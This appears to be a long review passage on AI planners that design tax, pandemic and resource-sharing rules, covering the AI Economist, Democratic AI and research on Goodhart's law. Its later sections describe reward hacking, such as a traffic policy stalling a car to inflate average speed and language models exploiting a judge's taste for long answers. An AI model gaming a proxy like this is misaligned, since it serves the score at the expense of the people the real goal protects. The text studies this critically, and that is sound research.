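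The 2020 experiments with human players came close to the second kind of test. Tacchetti and colleagues call the results "somewhat equivocal", which is about right. A tax schedule from a planner trained on equality times productivity did about as well as the Saez schedule on that score, and significantly better than all three rivals on income-weighted utility. But the two findings come from different batches of games, the players could not trade, and Zheng and colleagues excluded 14 of 125 games because output was very low. They had also picked the schedule from several candidates, knowing that it did well on both scores in simulation. The 2021 version omits the human experiments.

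### Does the method escape the Lucas critique?

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned against predicting the effects of a new policy from behaviour under an old one. For example, people who save most of a one-off tax rebate may spend much more of it if it comes every year. A model fitted to their old behaviour would then underestimate spending under the new policy.

Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", and they repeat this in the 2022 journal version. They argue that the workers relearn what suits them best whenever the planner changes the tax, so the planner always sees a response to the current policy.

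This solves the problem inside the simulation, which is an advance over models with fixed rules of behaviour. But the workers can relearn only their actions. The programmers fixed their skills, their taste for money and their dislike of labour. The workers also can't hide income, emigrate, retrain or vote. Zheng and colleagues chose skills and labour costs so that the spread of incomes would roughly resemble that of the United States in 2018. Many different assumptions about how people value money and effort could produce a similar spread under one tax schedule but very different behaviour under another. For a real country, the critique therefore applies to the assumptions used to build the workers. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

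### The pandemic version

The same group next tried the method on a simulation fitted to real data. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, modelled the US response to COVID-19. The participants were the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each of which chose how strict its restrictions should be. The planner was the federal government, which could pay every resident up to $55 a day. Each government had its own version of one score:

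*F* = α*H* + (1 − α)*E*

*H* is a health index based on deaths, and *E* is an economic index based on output. As restrictions go from the loosest possible to the strictest, *H* rises from 0 to 1 and *E* falls from 1 to 0. Trott and colleagues derived each government's α from the policies it actually adopted.

The learned policies started stricter than the real ones and relaxed sooner. In the simulation, they led to considerably fewer deaths and somewhat higher average unemployment. The federal score was 4.7% higher than under the real policies, and 33 of the 51 state scores improved. The planner spent $35 billion on payments, while the real government spent $630 billion. Payments raise a state's score, which helps explain why the states gained less than the federal government.

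Trott and colleagues then quadrupled the weight the federal government placed on health relative to the economy. Federal payments rose to $4.4 trillion, more than a hundred times the amount under the original weight, because payments offset the states' lost output and so make them willing to impose stricter rules. The planner again scored higher than the real policies, but the score used the new weight. An adviser relying on the planner would therefore have gone from recommending that the government cut its payments by more than nine tenths to recommending that it multiply them by seven.

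In this version, Trott and colleagues improved on the tax study partly by using a simple policy whose weights people can read. Most of the weights made sense, tightening restrictions as infections rose and loosening them as more people recovered or got vaccinated. But the policy also had a strong tendency to loosen restrictions simply because time had passed, which a designer might well want to remove. A deep network could have the same tendency without anyone noticing.

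The second improvement was to test how the learned policies would perform if the simulation were wrong. Trott and colleagues varied how strongly unemployment and infections responded to restrictions, and the learned policies still scored higher than the real ones in most cases, though not in some of the most extreme. They did not vary the scoring formula, so the test did not cover errors in the goal itself.

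The pandemic model is also more exposed to the Lucas critique than the tax model was, because only the governments in it learn. Infections and unemployment follow equations fitted to data from 2020, when people were living under that year's policies. The planner therefore couldn't learn whether residents would have tired of stricter rules and begun to ignore them.

### Workers made from language models

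*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li et al., 2025) replaced the simulated workers with 100 copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy played a character based on US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who worked more than 60 hours a week and saw higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers chose how many hours to work, and in one of two settings they also lost utility if they judged the tax system unsatisfactory.

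The planner was a language model too. Its prompt listed past tax rates with their scores, and it proposed changes of up to 20 percentage points per bracket. The underlying networks of the planner and workers stayed fixed, so all the learning took place in the text of the prompts. When the planner could change taxes every 8 steps, it reached only 62% of the best possible score, because workers had no time to adjust. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90%.

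With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93% higher than current US rates, and a Saez-style schedule scored 114% higher than those rates. The Saez schedule also scored higher than the planner's in a simpler setting with three brackets, although the paper's abstract reports gains over Saez solutions. Karten and colleagues found the Saez schedules by starting from the planner's schedule and searching nearby for improvements, so the Saez results are partly due to the planner. But a simple search could still raise the score, so the planner had not finished its task.

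The score is questionable because it divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income and adds up the results without rescaling the weights. If a worker's pre-tax income halves and their utility falls by a fifth, their contribution to the score rises by 60%, so the planner can gain from a change that leaves a worker poorer and less happy. There is no sign that it did so here, since pre-tax incomes stayed stable, but the formula would be risky to give to a stronger planner.

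Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third had about 25% less utility than they did. With 100 workers, the leadership changed almost every year and the welfare score rose and fell with it, sometimes exceeding the score under a fixed tax schedule.

Language-model workers are more varied than the ones in Gather-Trade-Build, and they can produce written explanations of their choices. But a small model's prediction of how an entrepreneur would react to a tax is not data on how real entrepreneurs react.

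### Larger economies, same yardstick

Other researchers have kept the original game and its score. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) uses a new planner to set taxes for workers who gather, trade and build, and again measures success as equality times productivity. A rival method in its tests raised equality but reduced productivity so much that this score fell. A designer who cared more about equality might have preferred the rival. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) continues this line of work with a tax game that has several groups.

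The simulations have also become much bigger. TaxAI, described by Rawat, can simulate up to 10,000 households that save, consume and work. In a version with 1,000 households, a 2025 planner by Mi and colleagues achieved four times as much output per person as the Saez schedule and nineteen times as much as the 2022 US federal schedule. No tax reform in a rich country has had an effect close to that size. Such a large gap probably means that the simulated households respond to taxes in ways that real ones would not, which is a good reason to examine the simulation before considering the tax.

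## What happened when machine-designed rules were tried on people?

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has tested learned rules on several thousand people who played online for real money. Its researchers ran two main programmes, both with groups of four who shared a fund. They rewarded the planner for winning the players' votes in the first programme, and based its reward in the second on the surplus, the total that participants take home.

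### The investment game

Most planners pursue a formula that their designers chose. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid choosing one, partly because AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative of the wider population. So they trained a planner to find rules that people would vote for, and called the approach Democratic AI.

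In the investment game, one player, the "head", receives 10 coins in each of ten rounds. The other three, the "tails", receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each depending on the group. Everyone privately decides how many coins to pay into a fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the four.

Koster and colleagues compared the planner's rule with three others, which they named after political philosophies. Suppose the three tails have 4 coins each and contribute them all, while the head has 10 and contributes 5. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

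- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone the same, here 6.8 coins each.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they paid in. The head gets 8 coins and each tail gets 6.4.
- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that each player paid in. The head paid in half and gets 3.9 coins, and each tail gets 7.8.

A first trial with 756 people showed a weakness in each rule. Under strict egalitarian division, contributions fell over the ten rounds, as they tend to under equal shares. Under the libertarian rule, the head paid in more and more, but the gap between head and tails stayed wide. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tails quickly learned to pay in, but the head's contributions stayed flat and were lower in groups with poorer tails.

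Arithmetic helps explain the head's reluctance. If all four players pay in everything under the liberal egalitarian rule, they get equal shares of the fund. The head then ends the round with 13.6 coins if the tails have 8 each, and with 11.2 if they have 6. But the head ends with 8.8 if the tails have 4 each, and with 6.4 if they have 2, so in those cases the head would do better to keep the original 10.

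### How the virtual players voted

Koster and colleagues trained their virtual players, neural networks that stand in for people, on records of about 4,000 people in pilot games. Each network predicted how many coins a person would pay in next, given what everyone had paid in and received so far.

The virtual players also voted on the rules. For each rule, the simulation added up a player's payouts from the fund over ten rounds and divided the total by the coins that player received per round. If the result was 1 higher under one rule than under the other, the player voted for that rule with a probability of about 80%. Koster and colleagues chose this measure because it best predicted real votes in the pilot games.

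The formula makes poor players' votes easy to win. One extra coin from the fund sways a player who receives 2 coins a round as much as five extra coins sway a player who receives 10. The formula also leaves out the coins players keep, so a head who keeps all 10 has a payout of zero. A head who pays in all 10 and gets 8 back has lost 2 coins, but the formula counts this as the better result. The planner could therefore win some virtual votes by getting players to contribute coins at a loss.

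The planner was another neural network, which used the four players' coins and contributions for the current round to set their shares of the fund. Koster and colleagues gave it no memory so that they could show its whole rule on a simple chart. Training took about ten million simulated games, half under the planner's rule and half under the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among many hand-made rules. The planner's reward was the number of votes it won.

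### The learned rule and the real votes

The planner's rule was a stricter version of the liberal egalitarian rule. It paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It was therefore generous to poor players who contributed and harsh on free riders, who let others fill the fund. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that in groups where all four players had the same number of coins, the rule paid contributors more than their contributions had earned, presumably so that they would learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

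New groups then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under one of its rivals, in varying order. Afterwards each player voted on which rule to play under again for more money. A rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
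| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |

The lead over the liberal egalitarian rule is the least secure of the three. The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), lists the votes separately for each level of inequality, and these total 1,768 instead of 1,744. On that count, the share would be 53.8%. The preprint also gives the shares the virtual players had predicted for the same contest.

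| Coins per round (head, then tails) | Predicted share | Real share |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

Simulations with virtual players predicted that the learned rule would win narrowly in every setting. Among real people, it won easily when everyone started equal, but it had no reliable lead in the two most unequal settings, where its combined share was 47.4%.

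Some of this variation is chance. When all four players have 10 coins, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, yet the learned rule won 64.5% of the votes against one and 59.9% against the other. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole spread from 43.5% to 64.5%. The planner's training did not reveal that its rule might lose where the tail players were poorest, because the virtual players did not behave or vote quite like real people in those groups.

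Koster and colleagues also tested the learned rule against human referees. They recruited 61 people who had already played the game, trained them for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In groups with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, 62.4% of players preferred the learned rule. The referees were less willing to give the player with 10 coins a low payout, and they gave too little to the players with 4 coins who contributed most of them. The referees had only a few practice games, compared with the planner's ten million, but they had a lifetime's experience of sharing with people and could remember what each player had done in earlier rounds, which the planner could not.

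The players did not know which referee was a machine. Koster and colleagues accept that some might have voted for the human if they had known. They also point out that players learned each rule by playing under it, and that people sometimes react differently when somebody describes a rule to them instead.

### Why the planner trained on rational players lost

Koster and colleagues tested whether a planner for the investment game needed human data or could train on simulated players who maximise their own earnings, as economic models often assume people do. They trained a second planner on players who adjusted their contributions after every round in whichever direction would have earned them more. These rational players voted by the same formula as the virtual players that imitated people. In a new trial, 57.2% of real players (421 of 736) preferred the rule from the planner trained on the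 imitations.

When starting coins were unequal, the second planner paid out mainly to the tails, who cast three of the four votes. Real heads soon stopped paying in, which hurt the tails too. Three tails with 2 coins each can turn their 6 coins into 9.6, or 3.2 each. If the head also pays in 10 coins and gets only 10 back, the tails have 15.6 to share, or 5.2 each. The second planner had presumably trained on heads who kept paying in for longer than real ones do.

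In groups where everyone had 10 coins, players did not clearly prefer either rule. Assuming that people are rationally self-interested may therefore be good enough when they start out equal.

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a planner can sometimes be trained without human data. The team trained its planner only on simulated learners that pursued their own earnings. The learners had ten steps to adapt to each version of the rule, and the planner's score covered all ten. The team then tried the rule on 236 groups of people with unequal starting coins, and it performed about as well as it had in simulation.

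This planner was rewarded for the average earnings of all four players, which gave it a strong incentive to keep the richest player paying in. A planner rewarded for votes can win three of the four votes without that player. The failure of the planner trained on rational players may therefore have come partly from its reward. But the human evidence in *The Good Shepherd* is weaker than it looks, because so many players dropped out that Balaguer and colleagues had to discard 39% of the responses.

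### Collecting new data as the rules change

In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tried to keep their virtual players up to date by collecting new human data each time the planner improved. They also wanted a method that needed no hand-made rules for the planner to compete against.

The team began with a rule that divided the fund at random. Each group played two games under it and voted for the one they preferred, without knowing that the rule was the same. The results still differed because people didn't play the same way each time, and the votes showed which results they liked. The team then trained virtual players on these records and had the planner compete against a copy of itself for the virtual players' votes. New groups played under the improved rule, and the cycle repeated.

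After seven cycles and 1,656 participants, the planner had stopped improving. Its final rule was again close to the liberal egalitarian one and treated heads harshly if they paid in too little. The similarity is somewhat reassuring because the planner started at random and did not compete against rules that the researchers had picked.

Virtual players trained on data from early cycles predicted people's contributions and votes less and less accurately in later cycles, because people changed their behaviour as the rule changed. A team that collects human data only once cannot detect this decline.

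In the final test, the learned rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. A lead that large could arise by chance almost 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold, so the paper's description of its rules as "consistently preferred" is too strong. At the group level, the learned rule did no better than its rival at combining high earnings with low inequality.

### What a majority vote leaves out

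A good argument for using votes as a reward is that the people who live under a rule judge it themselves, after trying it with their own money at stake, and no researcher has to decide how much equality is worth. But votes are still a proxy, and a rule can win them without achieving what its designers want.

A majority vote doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. Suppose a new rule takes 9 coins from the head, gives 1 to each of the three tails and wastes the other 6. If everyone votes for their own earnings, the new rule wins by three votes to one. A planner rewarded for votes would prefer it, even though the group is poorer and the head has lost nearly everything.

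Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, the "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as in most real societies. But this helps only if the minority is rich, and in a group with three rich members and one poor one, the same reward would favour the rich. They suggest adding terms to the reward that protect minorities, much as laws do. That could work, but somebody would have to decide whom to protect and how much, and voting was supposed to take that kind of choice away from researchers.

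The votes are also better evidence of self-interest than of fairness. After voting, players answered questions about the two rules, including which was fairer, which better encouraged collaboration and which would make them better off. Most of the answers helped to predict the votes, but the answer about personal gain was by far the strongest predictor.

The result of a vote also depends on the alternatives. The same learned rule won about two thirds of the votes against one rival and little more than half against another. The researchers had chosen the rivals, and the players voted between two finished rules and could not propose a third. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Democratic AI, call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy" because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

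### A shared pool that can run dry

In the investment game, players get new coins every round, however badly the last one went. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which everything comes from a common pool that the group can permanently empty. The pool starts with 200 units and can never hold more. In each round the planner offers some or all of it to the four players. They keep what they like and return the rest, which grows by 40%. The game lasted 40 rounds, though the players didn't know the number in advance.

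If the planner offers all 200 units and every player returns about 71%, the pool refills completely. The players can keep about 57 units between them every round, or nearly 2,300 over the whole game. But each player earns more in the current round by keeping more, and the pool can shrink fast. In a sample round from the study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), each player received 50 units. Two returned nothing, one returned 14 and one returned 28, and the pool fell from 200 to 58.8.

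The planner's reward was the surplus, everything the four players kept over 40 rounds. It had no term for equality. The planner trained on virtual players again, this time with a memory, so that it could respond to what had happened earlier in the game. Koster and colleagues compared it with hand-made rules from a single family:

offer = *w* × equal share + (1 − *w*) × proportional share

The equal share is a quarter of the pool. The proportional share depends on how much of the last round's returns came from that player. Everyone gets the same offer when *w* is 1, offers are fully proportional when it is 0, and they are a mixture when it is 0.5. Forty groups of four played under each of these three rules, and another forty played under the planner.

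### Equality after a collapse

| Rule | Gini of players' earnings | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Players still active in those games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.1 | 5% | all four |
| Mixed | about 0.1 | 30% | all four |
| Proportional | just under 0.4 | 60% | never all four |
| Planner | just over 0.2 | 65% | all four in more than half |

Under equal offers, players usually emptied the pool, since those who returned nothing got as much as everyone else. Proportional offers kept more games going, but a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and so had nothing to return from then on. In some games only one player was left, returning units to a pool that nobody else could use.

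The planner produced a surplus about 150% higher than the proportional rule, the best of the hand-made rules. Its outcomes were more equal than those under the proportional rule, but less equal than those under the equal and mixed rules.

A planner rewarded only for a low Gini coefficient would therefore have scored best with the two rules under which most groups ruined themselves, because the Gini was low when nobody earned much. Such a reward can cause levelling down that nobody intended, since a perfect score is easy to get. If the planner offers each player 50 units and everyone keeps all of it, the game ends after one round with a Gini of zero, but the group has earned 200 units instead of nearly 2,300.

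The AI Economist's reward, equality times productivity, would have avoided this mistake. Based on the figures in the table, the equality term is about 0.87 for the equal rule and 0.73 for the planner, but the planner's surplus is so much larger that its reward is still clearly higher.

The planner succeeded by changing its behaviour with the size of the pool. It made fairly equal offers when the pool was nearly full, but when the pool was low, it favoured the players who returned most and cut off those who returned little. These exclusions typically lasted one to five rounds, and then the planner made a generous offer that brought the player back in. To check that the size of the pool affected the planner's behaviour, Koster and colleagues gave it false figures for the pool in simulated games. When the figure was a tenth of the real amount, the planner behaved much like the proportional rule,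 and when the figure was too high, it divided the pool more equally.

Among the planner's games that lasted all 40 rounds, groups with a higher surplus also tended to be more equal, although the planner wasn't rewarded for equality. This is probably because people with nothing can't return anything, as in the network game of Oin and colleagues.

### The simpler rule that people preferred

Koster and colleagues found the planner's network hard to explain, so they tried to capture its main idea in a formula. They kept the family of hand-made rules but let *w* depend on the pool, *R*:

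*w* = (*R* ÷ 200)²²

When the pool is full, *w* is 1 and everyone gets the same offer. *w* falls to 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so the rule is nearly proportional unless the pool is almost full. The exponent of 22 came from a search with virtual players. It has to be high because a returning player needs an offer large enough to take part properly, and only a nearly full pool can supply one.

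In a second experiment, the simple rule produced about as much surplus as the planner, and both produced more than the proportional rule. The simple rule also had a lower Gini than the other two. The team then retrained the virtual players on 990 games and used them to train a new planner. In a third experiment, with 80 groups under each rule, the new planner produced more surplus than the simple rule, but outcomes were again more equal under the simple rule.

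The new planner did better than the simple rule on the score it was trained on. But players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and more likely to encourage cooperation, and they were keener to play under it again.

The surplus leaves out several things that could explain this, including equality. Another is that the planners, unlike the simple rule, sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount, as Koster and colleagues report in the preprint. Those players have good reason to feel badly treated, but the planner loses no reward if the pool recovers and they carry on.

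But the comparison put the planner at a slight disadvantage. Before the game, players under the simple rule read a clear explanation that it made offers to everyone when the pool was full and offered more to those who had returned most when the pool was low. Players under the planner read only that it aimed to make everybody as much money as possible. They may have disliked the lack of information more than the rule itself. Each player also rated only the rule they had just played under, whereas the voters in Democratic AI had compared rules directly.

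An equally clear explanation of the planner would make the test better, but it might be impossible to write. If it is, the players' preference for a rule they could understand counts against the planner, and the planner's reward could not reflect that preference.

A fourth experiment tested whether the planner's advantage would fade as people gained experience. Groups played three games in a row under either the new planner or the proportional rule. This time, players under the proportional rule received extra advice, including that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. From the first game to the third, the surplus still fell under the proportional rule but rose under the planner.

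### Adding a penalty for inequality

If the surplus alone gives too little weight to equality, the obvious fix is to add a penalty for inequality. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues trained versions of the new planner with an extra term that rewarded a lower Gini. They tried a range of weights for this term and ran 512 simulated games for each. As the weight rose, both the Gini and the surplus fell.

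But the penalty would not address some of the likely complaints. It depends only on players' final earnings, so it would be the same whether the planner treated a generous player well throughout or cut them off for three rounds and compensated them later. It also would not reward the planner for using a rule that people can understand. And a high enough weight on the penalty would favor letting the economy collapse, because the Gini coefficient was lowest when that happened.

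Koster and colleagues tried the penalty only on virtual players, so the results depend on how well those players imitate people. In this game, the simulations closely matched the real games in earnings, inequality and length. The virtual players even predicted how people would respond to the simple rule, which was not in their training data. They were much more accurate than the virtual voters in Democratic AI, perhaps partly because they only had to predict what people would return, not how they would vote.

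Koster and colleagues chose the first set of virtual players partly for accuracy and partly for earning a high surplus under the hand-made rules and a low one under random offers. This may have favoured players who respond well to sensible management. In the simulations, the first planner kept the pool going for 271 rounds on average, compared with 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under equal offers. No human group played a single game for more than 40 rounds, so applying the longer forecast to people assumes that their patience and goodwill would last that long.

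## Why does optimising a proxy pull it away from the goal?

The last planner for the shared pool earned more than the simple rule, but players preferred the simple rule. People who run institutions have long known that a score can rise without bringing them closer to what they want. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." dates from 1997.

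*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy pulls it away from the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism requires participants with aims of their own.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of luck. A ministry tries out 200 benefit procedures, each in a different town, and adopts the one with the best score. Every score reflects the quality of the procedure plus some chance, such as an easy mix of applicants, so the winner is probably both good and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and noise are independent and follow normal distributions:

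expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If noise makes up half the variance in scores, a procedure that scores 10 points above average is probably only 5 points better. Every imperfect measure has some shortfall like this. But under these assumptions a higher score still means higher expected quality, so noise alone can't explain why pursuing a score makes things worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of the problem to overcome, because a designer who knows how noisy a score is can discount it.

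Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Among ordinary courts, the faster ones may well be better organised, but experience with them is no guide to the quality of a court that decides every case in ten minutes. In the shared-pool game, more equal groups tended to earn more among the planner's surviving groups, but the groups with the lowest Gini coefficients of all were ones that collapsed.

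In causal Goodhart, the planner changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. An office that decides accurately gets few appeals, so the number of appeals is some guide to accuracy. If the planner introduces a $200 fee for appealing, appeals fall but accuracy does not change. The clearest example in Manheim and Garrabrant is a teacher who changes the grades. A teacher who drills pupils in test-taking is a milder case, because scores then become a worse measure of the pupils' other abilities.

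In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the proxy. Officials in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, as *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go, so that they would breed and supply more tails.

### What the score leaves out

An office divides 100 staff hours between speed and accuracy. With *s* hours on speed and *a* hours on accuracy, the goal is √*s* + √*a*, but the planner's reward is only √*s*. Because of the square roots, each extra hour on either one adds less than the hour before. The office starts with 20 hours on speed.

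| Hours on speed | Hours on accuracy | Proxy, √*s* | Goal, √*s* + √*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first, raising the proxy also serves the goal, because the office really was too slow. Past 50 hours, each further hour loses more in accuracy than it gains in speed, and by 80 hours the office has lost everything it gained. Somebody watching only the proxy would see steady progress throughout, even though the last hour adds 0.05 to the proxy and takes 0.95 off the goal.

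*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, for a wide class of goals, optimising a proxy pulls it away from the goal. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy counts only some. If optimisation converges, it drives every attribute that the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. As long as an omitted attribute is above that level, the planner can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts.

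Optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, because plenty of one thing then can't make up for a growing shortage of another. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall very far.

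The office example shows why the conditions matter. Accuracy can't get fewer than zero hours, so the score can't fall below 10. An office that started with all its hours on accuracy would also have scored 10, so it would end no worse than it began. If the goal were *s* + *a*, moving hours from one task to the other would never change it. Real offices are probably closer to the square-root version of the goal, since the first hours of checking catch the most obvious mistakes.

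Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of these in the score. Total welfare ends up below its starting point whichever two they choose.

A score can also do harm by rewarding things other than the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that is correct except that it gives a small reward for a step toward the goal. For example, a court might get 20 points for each judgment and, by mistake, 1 point for each preparatory hearing. If a judgment takes 100 days of work, the court earns 0.2 points a day from judgments, but it could earn 1 point a day by holding a hearing every day and never deciding a case.

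### When is a proxy completely safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy can be simpler than the goal without ever contradicting it. They use "policy" to mean a complete way of acting, including any use of chance. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the goal ranks the other higher. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the goal.

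Their main theorem is that, on a large enough set of policies, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the goal does, unless the proxy or the goal gives all policies the same value. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. A set is large enough if it contains some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. Both the set of all policies and the set of policies with close to the best possible proxy score are large enough, so ruling out low-scoring policies doesn't help.

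Three outcomes of the four-member fund show what this implies for a reward based on the Gini coefficient. Suppose the goal is to give the poorest member as much as possible.

| Final coins | Proxy, 1 − Gini | Goal, poorest member |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 10, 10 | 0.964 | 10 |
| 20, 8, 8, 8 | 0.795 | 8 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 0.795 | 4 |

If these are the only options, the proxy is unhackable, because it gives the last two outcomes the same score but never reverses the goal's ranking. That changes if the planner can mix the outcomes at random. A policy that produces 12, 10, 10, 10 in one round out of ten and 10, 4, 4, 4 in the rest has an average proxy score of 0.812. Producing 20, 8, 8, 8 every time scores only 0.795, although the poorest member then gets 8 coins instead of an average of 4.6.

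Changing the formula can't remove the problem unless the new formula ranks policies just as the goal does. Equality times productivity is therefore unhackable only for a designer whose goal ranks every possible policy the same way. Hardly any designer has such a goal, if only because the formula leaves out effort.

The standard is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, even if training would never lead from one to the other. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how much harm a particular Gini-based reward will do.

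If a planner chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always at least one unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy the goal's ranking, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified. That proxy may be no simpler than the goal, and the designer's own proxy may still be hackable, but people can check a short list pair by pair. The AI Economist's 1.8 billion tax schedules also form a finite list, but the list is too long to check, and a learner that picks schedules at random during training isn't confined to it.

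*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the main theorem from rewards to simulators. Even with a perfect reward, a planner can rank two policies in the wrong order if its simulated participants respond differently from real ones. In large sets of policies, such a pair almost always exists, and even a finite set doesn't guarantee that any imperfect simulator is safe. The risk is smaller over short periods because errors have less time to build up.

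### More capable planners and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when the learner becomes more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy. Five of the nine led to policies with a low true reward, and in four of those five the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks reached a certain size.

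One traffic proxy measured average speed instead of commuting time. Small neural networks let a car merge onto the motorway. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped car stuck.

The pandemic proxy included health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may rebel against strict rules when they see few infections. Some officials would call it a success, so whether it counts as a failure depends on whether political cost is part of the goal.

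Wrong weights did less damage than wrong measures. As the neural networks grew, only one of the four proxies with the right measures but the wrong weights led to a poor result, compared with four of the five that replaced a measure, dropped one or covered only part of the road network. These are small numbers, and longer training lowered the true reward for one of the seemingly harmless proxies. But the pattern fits what Kumar and colleagues found when they tried 27 sets of weights: the choice of weights hardly mattered, while the missing measure did. In most of Pan and colleagues' tests, the proxy and the true reward stayed positively correlated, so a positive correlation is poor evidence that a proxy is safe.

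Gao and colleagues measured the decline more precisely, using language models. They studied reward models, networks that predict which of two answers people will prefer, much as the virtual players in Democratic AI predicted votes. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against the small models and scored the results with the large one.

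The simplest of their optimisers, best-of-*n*, writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves from the original model by the KL divergence, which is large when a policy often does things that the original rarely did. For best-of-*n* it is roughly log *n* − 1. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score follows

true score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

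α is how fast the score improves at first, and β is how fast exploiting the proxy reduces the gain. The curve has the same shape as the staff-hours table. It peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces *d* inside the brackets.

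Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' findings. The results may differ because small networks couldn't find the trick of stopping the car on the slip road, whereas any language model can write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. A network also stood in for the human judges in this experiment, so the exact curve for real people could be different.

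### What later work has added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Such models often exploit judges' preference for longer answers. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so fixing one known flaw in a score may lead the optimiser to exploit another.

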